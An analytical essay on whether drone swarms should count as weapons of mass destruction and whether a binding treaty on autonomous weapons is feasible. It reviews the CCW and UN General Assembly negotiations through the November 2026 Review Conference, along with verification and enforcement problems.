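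She also argues that no operator could pay attention to thousands of drones at once, so a swarm of that size would be unpredictable and "inherently indiscriminate and disproportionate". The drones share information, so if one mistook a school bus for a target, it could prompt the rest to attack other school buses. She concludes that a swarm would never pass the legal review that Article 36 requires.

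Her real examples are much more limited. The United States tested 103 small Perdix drones in 2016, and in 2021 an Israeli swarm located Hamas fighters so that ground-launched missiles could strike them. Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, also thinks drones are becoming a new class of WMD, but reports that in mid-2026 AI usually guided only the last stretch of an attack. Autonomous drones still had trouble telling friend from enemy, and making them cooperate against defended targets was even harder.

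Choussat points out that drones need far less autonomy if the attacker doesn't care whom they kill, and expects such weapons within years. If so, a swarm built for massacre may arrive before the one in Viveros's bus example, which is designed to pick out military targets.

### Artillery and the loss of control

Defining a WMD by destructive effect alone would include many conventional weapons. If thousands of drones with ordinary explosives are a WMD because of the total damage they can do, so are thousands of artillery shells, or the bombers that burned Dresden. Kallenborn (2020) makes this objection in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, where he notes that such definitions would include large conventional bombs and the airliners of 11 September 2001. Comparing drones with chemical and biological weapons doesn't set a useful threshold either, because those weapons can also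 be used on a very small scale. An assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a single pellet of ricin, and a threshold low enough to include that attack would also include handguns.

Viveros's own article has a similar difficulty. She says that drones carrying chemical or nuclear weapons would only be vehicles, not WMD themselves. By that reasoning, drones carrying explosives also seem to be only vehicles, however many there are.

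She could answer that gunners choose where to aim their shells, while a swarm selects its own targets. That difference is real, but it separates a swarm from a barrage by loss of human control rather than by size. Kallenborn therefore applies the label only to armed swarms that both move and select targets by themselves. If humans control the targeting, Kallenborn sees no moral difference between a swarm and any other long-range munition. Viveros's wider definition includes swarms in which an operator controls each drone from the ground. For those swarms, only the size argument remains, and it applies equally to artillery.

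The narrower claim is also too strong, because of the word "inherently". Kallenborn agrees that nobody could supervise a huge swarm drone by drone, but a commander can control a weapon without watching every part of it. The ICRC wants rules that restrict an autonomous weapon's types of target, its area and duration of operation, and the number of attacks it can make. A swarm that hunts warships for twenty minutes on an empty sea might stay within such limits, though the same swarm over a city almost certainly would not.

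The error that spreads from drone to drone is harder to address. A designer could require several drones to agree before any attacks, but if they all run the same software, they may all misread the bus the same way. The ICRC warns that complex swarms may behave in ways nobody can predict or explain, and it would prohibit any autonomous weapon with that defect. Such a rule would cover a dangerous swarm of twenty drones as well as one of 5,000, without requiring proof of mass destruction.

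Under Article 36, each state reviews its own weapons, and a government could approve a swarm for use at sea. The United States is not a party to the protocol that contains the article. Viveros wrote five months later that these reviews may not be enough to keep AI systems within the law. If the reviews are that weak, there is little reason to be certain that no swarm would pass one.

### Mass killing and crimes against humanity

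Viveros also proposes that any WMD would satisfy the contextual elements of crimes against humanity, because it causes widespread harm by definition. She is right that these crimes, unlike war crimes, can occur in peacetime, which would matter if a government or terrorist group sent a swarm against civilians outside an armed conflict. Scale does matter, because the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court refers to a "widespread or systematic" attack.

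But besides scale, the statute requires that the attack be directed against a civilian population, that the accused know about it, and that it further a state's or organisation's policy to commit such an attack. Viveros mentions the civilian requirement but not the policy requirement. If a swarm kills hundreds of children because one drone misidentified a bus, nobody aimed at civilians and no policy called for the attack. A swarm that destroyed an armoured division in the desert might kill thousands of soldiers without harming any civilians.

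She notes that courts may infer a direct attack on civilians from the use of an indiscriminate weapon. That could help convict a commander who releases an uncontrollable swarm over a town, but a prosecutor would still have to prove a policy behind the attack. If the commander intended a massacre, the kind of weapon hardly matters, since many of the crimes against humanity in Rwanda in 1994 were committed with machetes.

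### What the label could achieve

Viveros hopes that calling swarms WMD would stigmatize them, deter states from using them and eventually build support for a ban, which she wants negotiators to include in a treaty on autonomous weapons. She also expects the label to bring swarms immediately under the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty, which forbid states to place WMD in orbit or on the ocean floor but do not define the term. Kallenborn agrees that both would apply, though neither would prevent states from flying swarms over cities. Viveros also cites Security Council Resolution 1540, but its obligations concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so calling swarms WMD would not extend it to drones carrying ordinary explosives.

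No authority can declare drone swarms weapons of mass destruction (WMD), so states would have to agree on the label. In a short version of his argument written for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn mentions a review that found twenty definitions of WMD in the US government alone. Some scholars would abandon the term because it lumps together very different weapons, but an article in War on the Rocks defends it as the only useful framework for judging whether drone swarms deserve the same treatment as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

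The most plausible effect of the WMD label is stigma, and there is some evidence that stigma affects public opinion. Kallenborn cites a 2012 poll in which 17% of respondents favoured American military involvement in Syria, rising to 63% if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. A similar reaction to swarms might make a government hesitate before using one. The label could also give other governments a pretext for war, as claims about WMD did in Iraq in 2003.

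The stigma would also deter some users less than others. Choussat expects the United States and China to acquire fully autonomous drones first, but thinks rogue states and terrorists have more to gain from using them for mass killing. Those users are the least likely to worry about condemnation. Inspectors would also have trouble catching cheaters because, as Kallenborn observes, full autonomy exists mainly in code.

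## Whether a new treaty is needed and where it should be negotiated

Viveros wants the ban on drone swarms to form part of a wider treaty on autonomous weapons. She argued for that treaty in December 2024, on a panel at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. People talk about responsible, ethical or safe AI, she said, but "no one really knows what obligations" follow for developers or operators, according to Digital Watch's transcript. An engineer who has to build a "responsible" drone, for example, doesn't know how long it may search for targets on its own, what error rate is too high or which data it must record.

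That is a good argument for detailed rules, but it doesn't show that the rules must be binding. A voluntary standard could set a maximum error rate, and a treaty that demanded "meaningful human control" could still leave the engineer puzzled. Viveros argues for binding rules because she expects enforcement to be an even bigger problem than implementation. She therefore wants a two-tier treaty overseen by a central authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). She warned that governments would only be drafting "dead paper" without cooperation from industry.

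Viveros is particularly worried about armed groups and criminals, because AI is cheap and often open source, and about the Global South. She said that nobody would use these weapons "in the global North, against the global North", and that the countries they will hit have no capacity to respond. Ukraine is an obvious exception. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, lists Ukraine with Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa as places where the use of autonomous weapons is growing, so her point fits most of the list. Olga Cavalli, dean of Argentina's defence university, said on the panel that developing countries tend to follow regulations that others drafted. She thought a global treaty would be ideal but difficult to achieve.

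### Consensus in Geneva and majorities in New York

The CCW, which meets in Geneva, has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly in New York has 193 members and decides by vote. Its resolutions don't bind states, but it can open treaty negotiations or adopt a finished text by majority. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty this way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. States that oppose such a treaty can decline to join it.

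Viveros thinks the CCW talks have achieved little. States have not reached consensus there, and she regards the non-binding principles of 2019 as the main result. On the panel, she welcomed the General Assembly's two series of resolutions, which are easy to confuse.

Austria has led a series of UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons, starting with resolution 78/241 in December 2023. Each text goes first to the First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament matters. The ICRC counted 164 states in favour in 2023. In 2024 the vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the full Assembly then passed the text by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical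 Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The General Assembly majority is very large, but states have mostly used it to encourage the CCW. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to every state. A year later, though, the Assembly called on the CCW to complete its draft elements with a view to future negotiations, as Stop Killer Robots reported.

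The Netherlands and South Korea started the other series of resolutions, on military uses of AI in general. The first was 79/239, in 2024. The Dutch ambassador, Ernst Noorman, told the panel that it had passed by 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions, but Stop Killer Robots gives those figures for that year's resolution on autonomous weapons. The next, 80/58, passed in committee in 2025 by 163 to 5 with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

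### What the CCW decided in 2026

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC urged governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. They renewed the call in August 2026, saying that the risks "have intensified" and that the CCW's Review Conference in November offered the clearest path to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

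The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) held its last session before that conference in early September. Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states supported negotiations by then, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the convention's members. The group's final report describes what a lethal autonomous weapons system is, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

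Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on cutting parts of the text that are central to Viveros's aims. She wants guidelines that apply while a system is being designed and developed, but the text no longer mentions those stages. She also wants rules for police and border guards as well as soldiers, but the text now covers only international humanitarian law, which doesn't govern ordinary policing. The states also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Without traceability, it is very hard for the family of someone killed by an autonomous weapon to find out why.

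Before the November conference, seven states, including Viveros's country, Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that little of the proposal survived the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules, but the account is detailed. By Friday afternoon the "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain. During the night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected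 to both phrases, and neither was in the draft by half past three.

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", and he is partly right. Under its 2023 mandate, quoted in a UN document (2025), the GGE was to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument", and now it has to write the instrument itself. But progress is slow. The previous Review Conference, in 2021, also ended with an agreement to keep talking, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021).

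### Whether existing law is enough

At the November conference, Russia argued that IHL already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited its own earlier paper, which said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. India has also held that existing law is sufficient. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel as another opponent.

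These governments have a point about Viveros's first tier. Using a weapon that cannot comply with IHL is already illegal, as when an army releases an uncontrollable drone over a town. A treaty banning weapons that "cannot comply" therefore seems to repeat an existing prohibition.

The 2023 appeal in the UN and ICRC's *Joint call by the UN Secretary General* answers that without a specific agreement, states can disagree about how the general rules apply. Suppose two armies own the same type of drone. One thinks that precautions allow it to search a district for ten minutes, and the other thinks a whole day is fine. Both can claim to follow IHL, and no existing rule settles the disagreement, but a treaty could. States have done this before. In 1995, CCW members agreed on a protocol that specifically bans blinding lasers, even though there had long been a general ban on weapons that cause unnecessary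 suffering. Russia and the United States both joined the protocol.

One of the November drafts gives another reason to doubt that the dispute is really about whether existing law is adequate. It would mainly have had states "clarify" or "codify" that law, with new rules only "where necessary". A government that thinks the law already settles the matter should find it fairly easy to write down what the law requires of a drone. But doing so would rule out some convenient interpretations, which is presumably the objection. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to advocacy groups, Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons. That explanation fits the record better than confidence in the Geneva Conventions does.

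### Norms first, or a treaty without the major powers

Chris Painter, the former US cyber ambassador, correctly doubted on the panel that states could agree on a treaty within two years. He blamed geopolitical divisions and the pace of the technology. He thought states should start by examining real uses of these weapons and saying which behaviour is good and which is bad, as they have done with norms for cyberspace, and that a treaty could come later.

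Painter's own example isn't very encouraging, because governments have argued for many years about when a computer system may respond automatically to a cyberattack, and he admitted that he hadn't seen much progress. Norms don't avoid the geopolitical problem either. The United States voted against the nonbinding 2025 resolution on military AI, and a few months later it declined to sign the nonbinding declaration of the REAIM summit in Spain. Its delegation objected to a global regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", Klare reports. The governments that refuse a treaty are also refusing much weaker measures, so it is hard to see what starting with norms would gain.

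Noorman also wanted a binding instrument on the two-tier model, and hoped it would be a new CCW protocol. All the large military states belong to the CCW. He accepted that their membership makes the talks harder, but thought it would make an agreement much more effective. Two years later, to keep those states on board, the majority gave up nearly everything it had asked for in return for two more years of talks.

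The alternative is for willing states to write a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 after the CCW had agreed only on weaker limits. Most of the world joined the mine ban, but China, Russia and the United States did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members the same way, perhaps faster if armies come to believe that keeping a human in the loop makes them too slow to survive. The treaty would give countries like Argentina a text they helped write, and it could stigmatize the worst weapons. It probably wouldn't restrain the armies that are furthest ahead, at least at first.

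Alexander Blanchard, who has compared autonomous weapons with targeting software, regards treaty or no treaty as a false choice. Governments can do a lot before a treaty is agreed. A defence ministry, for example, can require complete logs from its suppliers without international agreement. But it can't by itself make its enemies keep logs, and Viveros would need a treaty to achieve that.

### Whether any weapon would pass

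Viveros says that AI systems will never be perfect, and she has doubted that effective human judgment over them is attainable at all. If the permitted tier of her two-tier treaty admitted only perfect weapons, it would be empty and the treaty would be a total ban. Ram Mohan, a technology executive on the panel, came close to saying this. He said that buyers expect many weapons to have zero defects, and that current testing methods cannot establish this for AI. He wanted far more research and simulation before anyone drafts a treaty. Kevin Whelan of Amnesty International concluded instead that nobody should deploy a weapon that people cannot meaningfully control. Whelan's answer seems better, since armies are not waiting for the research.

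But IHL doesn't demand perfection from soldiers or machines, and not every autonomous weapon depends on the kind of AI that Viveros criticises. The Phalanx gun identifies incoming missiles by their speed and path, and very few civilian objects approach a warship that way. The Phalanx and some weapons that target warships on the open sea could stay in the permitted tier even if everything she says about learning systems is true.

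Viveros's test is whether a weapon "can comply," which is a problem because the answer depends heavily on where someone uses the weapon. She presented it as the test in the joint appeal, but the UN and the ICRC now propose a different one. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that they would ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people. Their version would make a very accurate machine for shooting soldiers illegal, while hers might allow it.

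The ICRC's line is more practical because an examiner can check whether a weapon targets people much more easily than whether it "can comply" with all of IHL. Unpredictability is harder to judge, and a treaty would have to set a limit on it. Otherwise each government would set its own limit in its weapons reviews, which Viveros doesn't trust. On the panel she asked for standards that would let people verify a system's guardrails "in a measurable way". Predictability and reliability are the obvious things to measure, but the GGE's report no longer mentions them.

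### What inspectors could inspect

IAEA inspectors measure and seal the uranium and plutonium that states declare, and install cameras. This works reasonably well because the material for a bomb is scarce and making it takes a large plant. Viveros herself told the panel that AI is nothing like this. Civilians and armies used it from the start, much of it is open source, and it is cheaper and less traceable than a uranium plant. These are good reasons to fear AI weapons, but also to think that an agency modelled on the IAEA would fail.

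Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, said that policy in general can't succeed without the technology to enforce it. A man in the audience said he had shown the forum a drone that cost $500 and could destroy a tank worth $10 million. Inspectors cannot count drones like that, and counting them would prove little because an army could delete the autonomous software before a visit and reinstall it afterwards.

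The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where Viveros once worked, may be a better model. Many dangerous chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so the organisation cannot treat every factory as a weapons plant. It inspects declared sites and investigates alleged attacks. An agency for autonomous weapons could examine strikes after the fact and audit manufacturers, which would provide some of the transparency that Viveros wants from industry. She also suggested that the OECD's monitoring of civilian AI incidents could be useful in peace and security.

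A chemical attack leaves traces in soil and blood, however, while the only clear evidence of an autonomous attack may be a log that the attacker holds. The agency could work only if the treaty required armies to keep those logs and hand them over. The United States, which objects to centralized control even in a non-binding resolution, would be unlikely to agree. Viveros could still call for a treaty without the agency. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors and seems to have worked well, though blinding lasers are much easier to recognise than software that makes a weapon autonomous.

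### Decision support systems and armed groups

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover Maven, because an officer approves each strike. Viveros thinks AI in targeting decisions could affect far more lives than autonomous weapons could, so by her own estimate the treaty she asks for would not cover the larger danger.

Amnesty's proposal suggests a way around this. Besides prohibitions and regulations, Whelan asked for a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. Such a duty could apply to an officer who approves strikes all day on a screen as well as to one who launches a drone, and a court could ask whether either had meaningful control. But it would be harder to negotiate, since it would affect how the most advanced armies already fight, and the mandate for 2027 and 2028 covers only lethal autonomous weapons.

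Armed groups are a different problem because they don't sign treaties. IHL still binds them when they are parties to an armed conflict, and since a 2001 amendment the CCW's rules can apply to rebels as well as governments in civil wars. A new protocol could do the same. But it wouldn't cover drug cartels or terrorist cells in countries at peace, and Viveros talks about these at least as much as about rebels. To reach them, a treaty would have to make states control exports and punish anyone who builds or sells a banned weapon, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with poison gas. This might stop a group from buying a finished swarm, but it would do much less to stop one from downloading free software and putting it on a $500 drone.
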